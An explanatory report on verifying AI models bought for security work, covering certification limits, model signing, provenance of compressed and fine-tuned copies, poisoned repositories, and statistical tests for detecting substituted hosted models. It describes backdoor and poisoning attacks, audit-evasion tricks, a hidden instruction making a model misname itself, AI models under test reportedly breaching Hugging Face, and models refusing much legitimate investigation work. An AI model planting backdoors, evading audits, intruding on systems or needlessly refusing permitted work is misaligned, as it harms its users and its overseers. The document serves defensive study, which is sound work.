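Dual_EC uses two published points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. The generator keeps a secret number *s*. It outputs most of the digits of a coordinate of *sQ*, and uses a coordinate of *sP* as its next secret number. Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number *e* such that *P* = *eQ*. That person can take one output, try the 65,536 possibilities for the missing digits, and multiply each resulting point by *e*. One of the results is *e*(*sQ*) = *sP*, from which the person can compute the next secret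 number and all later output.

In 2007, two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out that whoever chose the constants in Dual_EC, a random number generator in a NIST standard, could have kept a secret number that would let them predict its output. They could not tell whether anyone had such a number. In September 2013, press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had planted the weakness. NIST advised against using Dual_EC that month and later removed it from the standard.

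In the meantime, a FIPS 140 laboratory could only check that a module implemented Dual_EC as specified. The standard allowed developers to generate their own points, but according to Steve Marquess of OpenSSL, a widely used free encryption project, a module had to use the suspect ones to pass validation. In December 2013, OpenSSL's validated version of Dual_EC turned out to have a bug that stopped it from working at all. The bug protected users from the possible backdoor, but the validation testing had failed to catch it.

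A flawed benchmark could also favor language models that make mistakes. If the reference answers in an alert-sorting test label some type of intrusion as harmless, the models that miss it will score highest.

### Five ways a certificate can mislead

The first problem is narrow scope, because the vendor chooses what the laboratory examines. Ivanti's choice of profile is one example. Janovsky and colleagues describe another, a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that attackers could not connect a malicious device to the local network. A vendor could have its model certified for answering questions in a chat window and then sell it to the grid operator for sorting alerts. Or the laboratory could test Fable 5 without its filters, even though the filters would send many of the operator's alerts to an older model.

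A certified product's vulnerability search can be out of date within weeks. The laboratory last searched for public vulnerabilities in the newer version of Connect Secure on June 4, 2025, and NIAP certified it on June 27. On July 8, CIRCL's *Connect Secure*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, listed a flaw that Ivanti had fixed only in later releases. The flaw was fairly minor, since an attacker needed administrator rights to exploit it. But 59% of the vulnerabilities that Janovsky and colleagues matched to certified products became public after certification.

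Language models change faster than VPNs. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, so a year-long evaluation of Fable 5 would have ended long after the newer model arrived. Patel (2026), a former Common Criteria evaluator, notes in *SoK* that the vendor of a cloud service runs the only installation and changes it continuously, so the customer has no certified configuration to go back to. Self-hosted weights stay the same, but people keep finding new ways to trick the model.

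Many products with separate certificates can also share the same fault. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) mapped references among 5,394 certified products and found that at least 10% relied on a dozen components. The most heavily used was an Infineon chip on which 77 other products depended, directly or indirectly. It contained ROCA, an earlier flaw that let attackers work out private keys from public ones.

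Shared components make it hard to find out who is affected by a flaw. In June 2017 an Austrian health-care provider's warning about ROCA went to all EU members, but it named only two products and the company that had assembled them, not Infineon. Estonia's identity cards used a different chip with the same faulty Infineon library. The Estonian government didn't learn of the problem until early September, shortly before local elections in which people could vote online with those cards.

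The shared component in AI products is often the base model. The grid operator might buy a second alert sorter to check the first and then learn that both vendors had adapted the same open-weight model. Both products could miss the same intrusions, and their agreement would give the operator false confidence.

The Ivanti products stayed on NIAP's list for more than 14 months after the Inspector General's office had warned about them. Janovsky and colleagues found a certified product whose vendor took three years to fix three vulnerabilities that had been public before certification. Even prompt withdrawal helps only if buyers know which products they own. DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD's Actions to Mitigate Ivanti Connect Secure* (2025) describes officials who had heard about the orders on Ivanti devices but didn't apply them to their own VPNs, because their inventory listed the devices as Juniper.

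The vendor of a hosted model can switch it off within minutes, regardless of its certification status, but nobody can do that with open weights. If someone found a backdoor in a certified open-weight model, every downloaded copy would keep running until its owner acted, and the owner of an adapted and renamed copy might not realize that a warning about the original applied to it.

Finally, the vendor pays the laboratory. Janovsky and colleagues regard this as a conflict of interest that encourages laboratories to pass products that should fail. Patel argues that the pressure matters most in the search for unknown vulnerabilities. Most tests follow a script, but this search depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time, and a vendor can choose a less curious laboratory. Patel's example is a certified card-payment terminal that researchers defeated with a small hole in the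 case and a paperclip. Vendors also help pay for the requirements. Eurosmart (2026), an industry association, acknowledges that Infineon and three other companies sponsored the new protection profile for security chips.

None of this proves that a laboratory was lenient with Ivanti or Infineon, and both cases have simpler explanations. But a buyer can't rule out leniency, because the detailed evaluation reports are confidential. Outside evaluators of AI models have a similar problem even when they take no fee, because the developer usually decides who gets access and on what terms.

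### How much evaluation helps

Defenders of certification reply that these cases are only the failures, because nobody writes an advisory about a flaw that a laboratory caught in time. They have a point, since NIAP officials and vendors told GAO that evaluation removed flaws and improved development.

Patel's account shows what kind of flaw evaluators can catch. For example, an evaluator might find that a device supports nine encryption methods when the vendor claims twelve, accepts an outdated protocol it should refuse, or trusts a digital certificate that the evaluator has deliberately broken. An attacker could exploit some of these defects, but the vendor can sometimes resolve the discrepancy by amending the security target instead of fixing the product. Patel worked at one laboratory between 2019 and 2021 and makes no claim about how often any of this happens.

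The best statistical evidence comes from Janovsky and colleagues, who compared products' assurance levels with the vulnerabilities that became public while their certificates were valid. Products with higher assurance levels tended to have vulnerabilities that were less severe on average, with a correlation of −0.28 (0 means no relationship, and −1 means one quantity always falls as the other rises). They did not have noticeably fewer vulnerabilities, as the correlation between assurance level and number of vulnerabilities was −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

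This only partly supports the defenders of certification. A company that pays for a demanding evaluation may write careful software anyway, and the study has no matched group of uncertified products for comparison. It also leaves out smart cards, whose makers rarely report flaws to the public database. The requirements most strongly linked to severity, at −0.35, were those on how the vendor tracks versions and components. This is consistent with certification improving development, but also with well-organized companies finding those requirements easier to meet.

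Roche's behaviour is perhaps better evidence that evaluation is useful. When Infineon offered him a chip with the corrected library, he declined to test it, saying he could hardly confirm the fix without the source code. He left the job to the evaluation laboratories, which had the code.

It's less clear that a laboratory could do as much for a language model, which, unlike an encryption algorithm, has no specification to test against. Patel considers it an open question what a security requirement for a machine-learning classifier should state and how a laboratory would test it.

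## Establishing where a model came from

A buyer can check part of a model's origin, or provenance, even without a specification for correct answers. Suppose the grid operator decides to self-host and finds a suitable open-weight model on Hugging Face, the best-known public hub for sharing models. Each model there has a repository, named in the form Author/ModelName, that contains its weights, configuration files and documentation.

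Several parties may have handled the files before the operator downloads them. The developer trained the original weights and uploaded them. Someone else may have fine-tuned them (trained them further on specialized data such as security logs) and uploaded the result under a new name. A third person may have compressed that version to run on cheaper hardware. The operator needs to know who carried out each step and whether anyone altered the files in between.

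### Hashes and signatures

The simplest check is to compare the file's hash with the one the developer published. With SHA-256, a common hash function, changing "hello" to "Hello" changes the start of the 64-character hash from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash as a given one, so a match shows that the download is the developer's file.

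The operator has to get the published hash from somewhere safe, though, because an attacker who can replace a file in a repository can probably also replace the hash displayed next to it. Digital signatures solve this problem with a pair of keys, one that the developer keeps private and one that the developer publishes.

Here is a toy version. The developer's private key is 7 and the public key is the pair (3, 33). Suppose the file's hash is 4. The developer raises 4 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and publishes the remainder, 16, as the signature:

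4⁷ mod 33 = 16

Anyone can check it with the public key:

16³ mod 33 = 4

The result matches the file's hash, so the signature is valid. If an attacker changes the file and its hash becomes 5, the old signature still gives 4, so the check fails. To make a new signature, the attacker would need the private key, 7. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the private key from the factors of 33, so real keys of this type are hundreds of digits long.

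A model consists of many files, and signing each one separately would be tedious. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe the industry's solution in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, which the Open Source Security Foundation released in June 2025. The signing program hashes every file, including the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), and signs a single list of the hashes. The signature goes in a separate file, so the model doesn't change. To verify the model, the operator's software checks the signature on the list, hashes the local files and compares the results with the list.

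Publishers can sign models with a company certificate or a bare key. They can also use Sigstore, a free service that issues a short-lived certificate tied to a login identity, so there is no long-lived key to steal. In every case, the operator has to decide whose signature to accept, because an attacker can sign a model too.

Signing the whole bundle matters because the prompt template and configuration also affect the model's answers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through these files that works when the publisher has signed only the weights. The attack fails if the publisher signs the whole bundle and the user verifies all of it each time the model runs.

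Signing used to be rare. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories, or 0.21%. Some large publishers have since adopted it. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle hub has integrated the specification.

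Users have been slower to check signatures. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), signature checks still have to be enforced manually at download. Even NVIDIA's serving software automatically compares only checksums, according to the company's *Model Signature Verification*, so customers have to verify the signature separately. This takes only a few commands, so they have little excuse for skipping it.

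### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed these files and that nobody has changed them since. It can't show what happened to them before signing. NVIDIA signs its models just before publication, so if an insider had swapped the weights the previous day, the signature would still be valid. For this reason, CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication.

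The signer of a model may not be its developer. NVIDIA illustrates its "signed" badge with a copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. The signature shows that NVIDIA published this copy, but the buyer is relying on NVIDIA to have received it intact from Meta.

A publisher can also sign statements about a model, such as a list of the datasets used or a benchmark score. The signature proves who made the statement, so the publisher can't later deny it or quietly edit it, but the statement may still be false. CoSAI acknowledges this, and its remedy is for buyers to trust a signer less if they catch it lying.

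A model can carry a valid signature even if someone poisoned its training data to plant a backdoor. Cryptographic proof that particular data produced particular weights would be better, but *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that current methods cannot provide it efficiently.

### Compressed copies and fine-tuned descendants

Many people who run models on their own machines use compressed copies, which store each weight in about 4 bits instead of the original 16. Compression changes the file, so the developer's hash and signature no longer match it. The person who compressed the model can sign the new file, but that signature doesn't show that the file was made from the developer's weights.

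The obvious way to check where a compressed model came from is to repeat the compression and see whether the same file comes out. Software projects already do this with their packages. When the Debian project rebuilt one release of its widely used version of Linux, more than 96% of the packages came out identical. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) investigated whether anyone could do the same for models, using the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models. Of the 198 with usable files, none recorded everything a third party would need to repeat the compression.

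The source weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of the 198. No repository had a full record of the build environment, including the compiler and the type of processor, and this environment changes the weights. A processor can compute *ab* + *c* in one step and round once, or in two steps and round twice. The compression program searches for the best scale for each block of weights, and a tiny difference in rounding can change which scale it chooses.

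Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories. Using only the information on the model cards, they reproduced one of the eight and none of the 4-bit files. The cards lacked the rounding setting and the precision the publisher had chosen for each part of the model. When Liu and Tsai supplied both, seven of the eight files matched exactly on an ordinary PC processor. They also recomputed one publisher's calibration statistics from the same text and got slightly different results. Using the recomputed statistics changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of numbers, so a verifier needs the publisher's original statistics file.

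These results are fairly encouraging, because publishers could make recent files checkable by recording a few more settings. For now, the grid operator would do better to download the developer's original weights, verify them and compress them itself. An exact rebuild would not protect against a malicious developer who had designed the weights to misbehave only after compression, because it would reproduce the same flaw.

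Fine-tuned descendants are harder to check. Repeating the fine-tuning would require the data, the settings and similar hardware, and might still not give identical weights. The operator can compare the descendant with its supposed parent, because fine-tuning usually changes most weights only slightly. A close resemblance supports the claimed ancestry but doesn't show what the extra training taught the model. CoSAI proposes that each party sign its own version and link it to the signed version it started from. The operator would have a complete chain of signed versions only if everyone who handled the model took part.

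### Malicious files and recycled names

Loading some model files can run malicious code on the operator's computer. Older models often come in pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as numbers, and the computer may run those instructions while loading the file. An attacker could use them to get into the operator's network before the model has sorted any alerts. The newer safetensors format avoids this by storing only numbers and their descriptions. According to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), the model hub Hugging Face scans for malware and unsafe pickle files and uses two outside scanning services, while PyTorch Hub does no automated scanning.

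A safe weights format doesn't protect anyone who runs the other files in a repository. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model, copied its documentation almost word for word, and included a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows machines (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). The repository was among the most popular on Hugging Face, so popularity is not a reliable sign of safety. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, a count that HiddenLayer thought was almost certainly inflated.

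When an organization deletes its Hugging Face account, a stranger can also register the old name and upload a different model under the same path. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, tested this on Google's and Microsoft's cloud model catalogs, which both still listed models whose original authors had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered two of the abandoned names and uploaded models with harmless proof-of-concept backdoors. When they deployed those models through the catalogs, they gained access to the cloud environments running them. Google now scans for orphaned models every day.

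The danger is harder to notice if the original owner transferred the model before deleting the account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so the old name keeps working until someone registers it and the redirect stops. Unit 42 found thousands of public software projects that referred to names anyone could register.

The operator can easily guard against this by specifying the exact revision of the repository it wants, which a stranger's replacement would not contain. For important systems, Unit 42 recommends scanning the model and then keeping a private copy. A private copy also protects the operator if the hub itself has a security problem. In July 2026, intruders, later traced to OpenAI models under test, got into some of Hugging Face's internal systems. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, according to its *Security incident disclosure*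 (2026), but an operator with its own verified copy would not have had to rely on that finding.

### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials lists a product's components, so an owner can quickly find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects the product. An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets to the list. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can both identify a model, its supplier, license and hash, and link it to the datasets and earlier models it was built from. SPDX has separate profiles for AI models and for datasets, with fields for how the developer trained the model and whether the data included sensitive personal information. CycloneDX attaches a machine-readable model card with details such as performance, intended use and limitations.

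Most publishers leave out much of this information. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an existing tool to generate CycloneDX records from the public documentation of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average record scored 54 out of 100 for completeness, and the best scored 68.7.

| Information | Share of records that contain it |
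|---|---|
| Model name and version | 100% |
| License | 73% |
| Link to a code repository | 59% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Research paper | 14% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 10% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |
| Intended use | 0% |

The average score of 54 overstates how well the records document a model's history, because every record earned 20 points for basic fields such as a format name and serial number. The zero for intended use may partly reflect a limitation of the tool, since many model cards discuss intended use in prose that the tool may not extract. The 39% for datasets is more worrying for provenance. Even when a record names a dataset, it doesn't prove that the developer used that dataset or that they used no others.

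An accurate bill of materials can also fail to reveal a backdoor. In the XZ Utils case, a contributor to a compression tool used in most versions of Linux spent three years gaining the project's trust and then inserted a backdoor. Just Security's *Hiding in Plain Sight* points out that the tool would have looked like a normal component in any such list.

### What an API customer receives

A hosted API customer has a shorter chain to check. It connects to the vendor's servers over an encrypted connection that confirms whose servers they are. If the vendor trained the model itself, no third party has compressed or renamed it. But the customer gets no files to hash, so everything it knows about the model's history comes from documents.

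A model card describes a model's purpose, performance and limits. System cards are longer and focus on safety testing. Both tend to be brief about the model's origins. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 covered the training data in about a paragraph, listing broad sources such as public web pages, data from third parties and contractors, and material from users who had agreed to its use.

Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation for regulators, give separate documentation to companies that build the model into their own systems, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. The documentation for companies must cover the type and origin of the training data and how the developer selected it. A grid operator in the EU that built its own alert sorter around a hosted model could probably ask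 for this documentation. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before that date in 2025.

The Act also protects trade secrets, so the public summary may not give the operator much detail. The European Commission's template for the summary calls for the names of large public datasets and, for scraped web pages, the top 10% of internet domains by volume of content, with a lower requirement for small companies. For data licensed commercially from rights holders, developers only have to disclose that they used some and whether it was text, images or another type. The operator might learn that a developer scraped a particular security forum, but not which posts.

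Developers who release a model under a free and open-source license, and publish its weights, architecture and usage information, are exempt from preparing the first two sets of documents, but they still need the copyright policy and the public summary. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. A self-hosting operator may therefore receive less documentation than an API customer, even though it has the weights.

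### Why the training data stays out of reach

An operator who has the weights can't reconstruct the training data from them. Meta trained the smallest version of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 60 terabytes of text, while the model's 8 billion weights take up 16 gigabytes. The text is almost 4,000 times larger than the model, so the model can't contain most of it. Researchers can extract some passages that a model has memorized, which proves that those passages were in the data, but failing to extract a passage doesn't prove that it was absent.

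An API customer can try the same extraction through prompts, with less access and with the vendor's filters in the way.

A few developers publish the data as well. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, releases its OLMo models with the training data, the code and intermediate versions of the weights. Apertus, from a group of Swiss public institutions, comes with the code and instructions for rebuilding its dataset. The grid operator could search OLMo's data for documents about its own control systems, or for text that someone had planted. To confirm that this data produced the model, it would have to repeat the training, which is far beyond its budget, and rounding differences could still prevent an exact match. It could more realistically pay a specialist to repeat a short stretch of the training between two intermediate versions. However, these models are considerably weaker than the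 leading ones, so the operator would probably be accepting more missed alerts in return for a better-documented history.

### Country of origin

Governments often deal with this lack of evidence by restricting suppliers from particular countries. The Pentagon's *DoD Commercial-Off-the-Shelf (COTS) Information and Communications Technology Supply Chain Risk Management* (2025) tells buyers to exclude certain equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies, and products from the Russian security company Kaspersky. It also lists foreign ownership, control or influence as a risk "whether or not exercised", so buyers don't need to show that the supplier has done anything wrong. The memo doesn't mention AI models, but other rules cover them. In February 2025 Australia ordered government agencies to remove products, apps and web services from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The US defence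 authorization act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Pentagon to keep AI developed by DeepSeek off its systems.

Rules like these are easy to apply, and they address a real risk. A government can put pressure on a company under its jurisdiction, and no test available to a buyer can show that a model has no hidden behaviour. A defence ministry can therefore reasonably refuse a model from a rival state even if it passes every test.

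A model's country of origin is evidence of who could have tampered with it, not of whether anyone did. Just Security describes easyjson, widely used free software maintained by engineers from a Russian company whose chief executive is under US sanctions. The association drew scrutiny, but nobody identified any malicious code. An approved country of origin doesn't prove that nobody tampered with a model either, since an insider or a hacker can alter an American one.

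The argument for a ban is also much stronger for a hosted service than for downloaded weights. Chinese authorities could obtain alerts sent to a server in China. The same developer's weights cannot send anything back if they run on an isolated machine in the operator's own building. Hugging Face relied on this when it investigated its July intrusion. It first tried Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines, and neither the attack data nor the stolen credentials left its systems. The remaining risk was that the model might give bad answers, by accident or design.

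Avoiding Chinese models limits a self-hosting buyer's choice more than an API customer's, because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. It can also be hard to do reliably. A European or American company can fine-tune a Chinese model, rename it and sell it as its own, and the only public sign may be an optional line in the documentation. A grid operator that has to avoid Chinese models should require its supplier to name every earlier model the product was built from, and make the supplier liable if the list is wrong.

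## Checking that the model running is the model bought

A grid operator that has traced where its model came from still has to check that the same model is sorting its alerts. If it hosts the model itself, it can answer most of that question by checking a hash of the weights files. If someone else hosts the model, the operator sees only the text it produces. A small model costs much less to run than a large one, so a host could increase its profit by charging for the large one and secretly answering with the small one.

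Hosts also make honest mistakes and serve the right weights badly, and most of the difficulty in testing comes from this.

### Deciding from samples

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, treat the question as a statistical test. For any prompt *x*, the advertised model gives each possible answer *y* with some probability *P*(*y*|*x*). The buyer sends prompts and receives answers from whatever the provider really runs, with probabilities *Q*(*y*|*x*). It then has to choose between two hypotheses:

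- Honest provider: *Q*(*y*|*x*) = *P*(*y*|*x*) for all the prompts the buyer uses.
- Substitution: *Q*(*y*|*x*) ≠ *P*(*y*|*x*) for some of them.

A single answer rarely shows whether the provider is running the model the buyer paid for, because another model could have given the same answer. Any test will therefore make some errors. Its false alarm rate is the probability that it flags an honest provider, and its power is the probability that it flags a dishonest one. A buyer needs both numbers, because a test that never flags anyone has no false alarms but also no power.

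Suppose the operator sends the same ambiguous test alert 25 times. The model it bought answers "file it" 90% of the time and "look at it today" 10% of the time, while a cheaper substitute answers "look at it today" 30% of the time. If the operator complains when six or more answers are "look at it today", it will raise a false alarm 3% of the time and catch the substitute 81% of the time, provided the substitute answers every request.

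Now suppose the host sends only one request in ten to the substitute. The share of "look at it today" answers barely moves:

0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12%

The same test now catches the host 7% of the time, hardly more often than it flags an honest host. The gap between the two models' answers has shrunk by a factor of ten, and the number of answers needed grows roughly with the square of that factor. The operator would need roughly 1,500 answers to catch the host about 80% of the time again.

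The operator handles 2,000 alerts a day, so it could send 1,500 requests. But a shift of two percentage points could also have an innocent cause, such as a host that rounds its numbers differently. More samples would make the operator more certain that something differs, but wouldn't show whether the cause is innocent.

### Comparing whole answers

Real answers are longer than two words, so a test needs some way to compare texts. In 2024 Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed model equality testing, a two-sample test that compares a batch of the host's answers with a batch from a trusted copy of the model. It uses a quantity called maximum mean discrepancy:

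MMD² = E[*k*(*a*, *a*′)] + E[*k*(*b*, *b*′)] − 2E[*k*(*a*, *b*)]

Here *a* and *a*′ are two answers from the trusted copy, *b* and *b*′ are two from the host, *k* counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, and E is an average over pairs. If the host is honest, answers from different sources agree as often as answers from the same source, so the result is zero.

In the alert example, treating each answer as one token, two answers from the genuine model agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Two answers from the substitute agree 58% of the time, and an answer from the genuine model agrees with one from the substitute 66% of the time. The discrepancy is 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08. If the substitute gives only 10% of the answers in the tested batch, the discrepancy falls to 0.0008. To decide whether a discrepancy is too large to be chance, the tester repeatedly shuffles answers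 between the two batches and recomputes it.

Cai and colleagues tried this and several other methods against a host that wants to avoid detection. Their hardest case was quantization, in which the host stores the same model at lower precision:

| Method | What happened |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognize a model's style | Accuracy of about 50% at telling a model from its 8-bit version, the same as guessing |
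| Ask the model what it is | It usually gave its family and developer, but it rarely gave its size or precision correctly, and a hidden instruction could make it give another name |
| Model equality testing | Little power on smaller models; on larger ones, no better than chance when the host replaced 20% of the answers with those of an 8-bit version |
| Compare benchmark scores | Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test and its 8-bit version 77.8% |
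| Compare the most likely answer word for word | No exact match in 100 queries between any hosted API and a local copy, even for the right model |
| Compare token probabilities | The strongest of the software methods, where the host reveals them |

The classifier does much better when the substitute is a different model. Earlier work by another group reported about 98% accuracy in telling unrelated models apart and about 80% for larger and smaller models in the same series.

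Substituting an 8-bit version that scores within half a point of the original may not matter much for general office work. It could matter more to the operator, because an average over thousands of exam questions could hide a change in how the model handles one rare type of intrusion. The operator would do better to test on its own alerts than to worry about numerical precision itself.

Token probabilities help the buyer identify the model because they contain far more information than the text. Two models may both answer "file it" but give that answer different probabilities, such as 0.91 and 0.84. Many APIs can return these probabilities with the text. In March 2025, OpenAI returned them for the 20 most likely tokens at each step, while Anthropic returned none. Different hardware and software change the probabilities slightly, so the buyer has to allow some tolerance.

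A host can also recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the real model, which defeats any audit that uses public benchmarks. The operator can guard against this by mixing a few hundred old alerts in with the live ones, because the old alerts are unpublished and look exactly like its daily traffic.

### Allowing for honest differences

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), an October study from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses the ways hosts can differ even when they run the same model. Hosts choose their own temperature (how random the answers are), add penalties for repetition, and insert default instructions, usually without telling anyone. The test therefore has to compare a host with a range of legitimate set-ups.

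The buyer first runs the claimed model on its own machine and feeds it the text that the host returned. At each token, it computes the surprisal *s*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. It also computes the average surprisal *H* and the variance σ² that the model's own choices would produce at that point. Each answer then gets a score:

*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √(Σσ²)

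If the claimed model wrote the answer, *z* should usually be near zero. A high score means the answer contains tokens the claimed model would rarely have chosen. The test then picks the one temperature at which the scores of the whole batch balance around zero, which removes most of the effect of the host's settings. Finally, it counts the answers that still score above 3. The buyer sets the threshold beforehand by running the model itself under 16 to 19 plausible configurations.

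Counting outliers works better than comparing averages when the host replaces only a few answers. If the host replaces 10% of a batch of 200 answers, about 20 come from the substitute model. If half of those are outliers, the buyer counts about ten, which is above the threshold of seven used in one of the experiments.

The experiments used 143,955 responses, including answers from 26 hosts of two open-weight models that Mei and colleagues judged honest from the hosts' documentation and a short probe. At 200 requests per audit, the false alarm rate was 6.9% at the worst host and under 1% at most of them. The table gives the power for short answers, again with 200 requests:

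| Model claimed | Model mixed in | 5% replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a cheaper relative | 23% | 73% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another developer's model | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a cheaper relative | 29% | 89% | 100% |

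The test caught a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute and request type. In the short-answer experiments comparing the two methods, model equality testing caught none, given the same number of requests and the same range of legitimate set-ups. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took between two and eight minutes on one graphics processor (GPU).

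These results are good, but the test has gaps. On longer answers, it caught the previous Qwen release, served from its developer's own platform, at most 7% of the time, even when that release replaced a quarter of the answers. On short answers, it almost never flagged hosts that had compressed the weights to 4 bits. It did flag a host that openly inserts its own instructions, in 79% of audits on short answers and 99% on longer ones, and the operator would probably want to know about those instructions too. The test also depends on including the right legitimate set-ups. Without those that use repetition penalties, it would have flagged Qwen's own developer in 27% of audits.

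Mei and colleagues simulated the substitutions by mixing real answers, so the power figures don't measure how often hosts cheat. An operator that gets one positive result would be wise to repeat the audit with new alerts before accusing anyone.

### When the buyer has no reference copy

API-TAIL and most of the other strong tests need the claimed model's weights. Customers of Claude or GPT don't have those weights, so they have no *P* to compare the answers with.

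A buyer that goes through a middleman can partly check the model by comparing it with the vendor's own API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this for "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer well-known models at a discount or in countries where the vendor doesn't sell. The paper identified 17 such services, which 187 research papers had used, and tested 24 endpoints from three of them. Eleven endpoints failed a fingerprint test, which sends specially designed questions and compares the answers with those of known models, and three more deviated substantially. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's API and about 37% through the resellers.

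Zhang, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a failed fingerprint doesn't prove what the reseller was running or that it meant to deceive. Even so, the 47-point drop is reason enough for a buyer to avoid the reseller. A grid operator is unlikely to buy from an anonymous reseller directly, but the supplier of a finished alert-sorting product might, so the operator should ask for documents showing how the supplier gets its access to the model.

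If the operator buys directly from the vendor, it can compare the service's answers only with earlier answers from the same service. When it accepts the model in March, it can save several hundred answers to a set of alerts, with token probabilities if available. It can then send the same alerts again every week, using the March answers as *P*. This comparison can show that the service has changed since March, but not that it was the advertised model then.

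If the vendor cooperates, an auditor could also check the reasoning summary, the short account of its working that some hosted models show beside the answer. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this. The auditor secretly picks about 30% of the vocabulary for each model, trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words more often in its summaries, and later counts them. At a 1% false alarm rate, the method caught on average 99.9% of substituted summaries on mathematics, 97.5% on general questions and 100% on programming.

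The models had between 1.5 and 7 billion weights, far smaller than frontier ones. Translating the summaries into another language and back cut average detection to 79%. In the worst case, the check accepted 63% of the summaries from a substitute model trained to imitate the marked ones. A more basic weakness, which Zhang, Sun and colleagues point out, is that the design checks only the summary. A vendor could use the expensive model to write the summary and the cheap one to sort the alert. A single buyer is unlikely to persuade a closed-model vendor to let an outsider train add-ons for its model, though a regulator might.

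### The right weights with the wrong answers

A model's answers can get worse even when the provider has not substituted a different model. Three bugs made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025, and Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains what each one did.

From August 5, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. The routing was "sticky", so if a user's first message went to the wrong server, later ones usually did too. The error affected at most 0.18% of requests for the same model on Amazon's cloud and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

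In late August a misconfigured group of servers began to give high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters.

The third fault was in the step that picks the next token. Two parts of the calculation used different precision and sometimes identified different tokens as the most probable, so the most probable token could disappear from the list of candidates. Engineers had added a workaround for a symptom of this in December 2024. They removed it in August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause, and exposed a deeper bug that could make the same prompt work once and fail the next time.

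A hash of the weights would have matched throughout. Anthropic's own benchmarks also missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. Weekly comparison with saved answers might have caught the routing error at its peak. If answers to misrouted requests differed as much as the substitute's did in the alert example, detecting the error would take about 600 answers at the peak rate of 16% and about 220,000 at the original 0.8%.

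Anthropic stated that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. That may well be true, but customers could not check it.

Changes to the software around a model can have a similar effect. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains a decline in its programming tool in March and April 2026. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug had repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and a new instruction to keep answers short had hurt coding quality. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem with that instruction, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop. Customers who called the API directly were unaffected. The operator would therefore have some protection if it called the API itself and wrote its own instructions. A finished alert-sorting product could change in any of these ways while its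 model name stayed the same.

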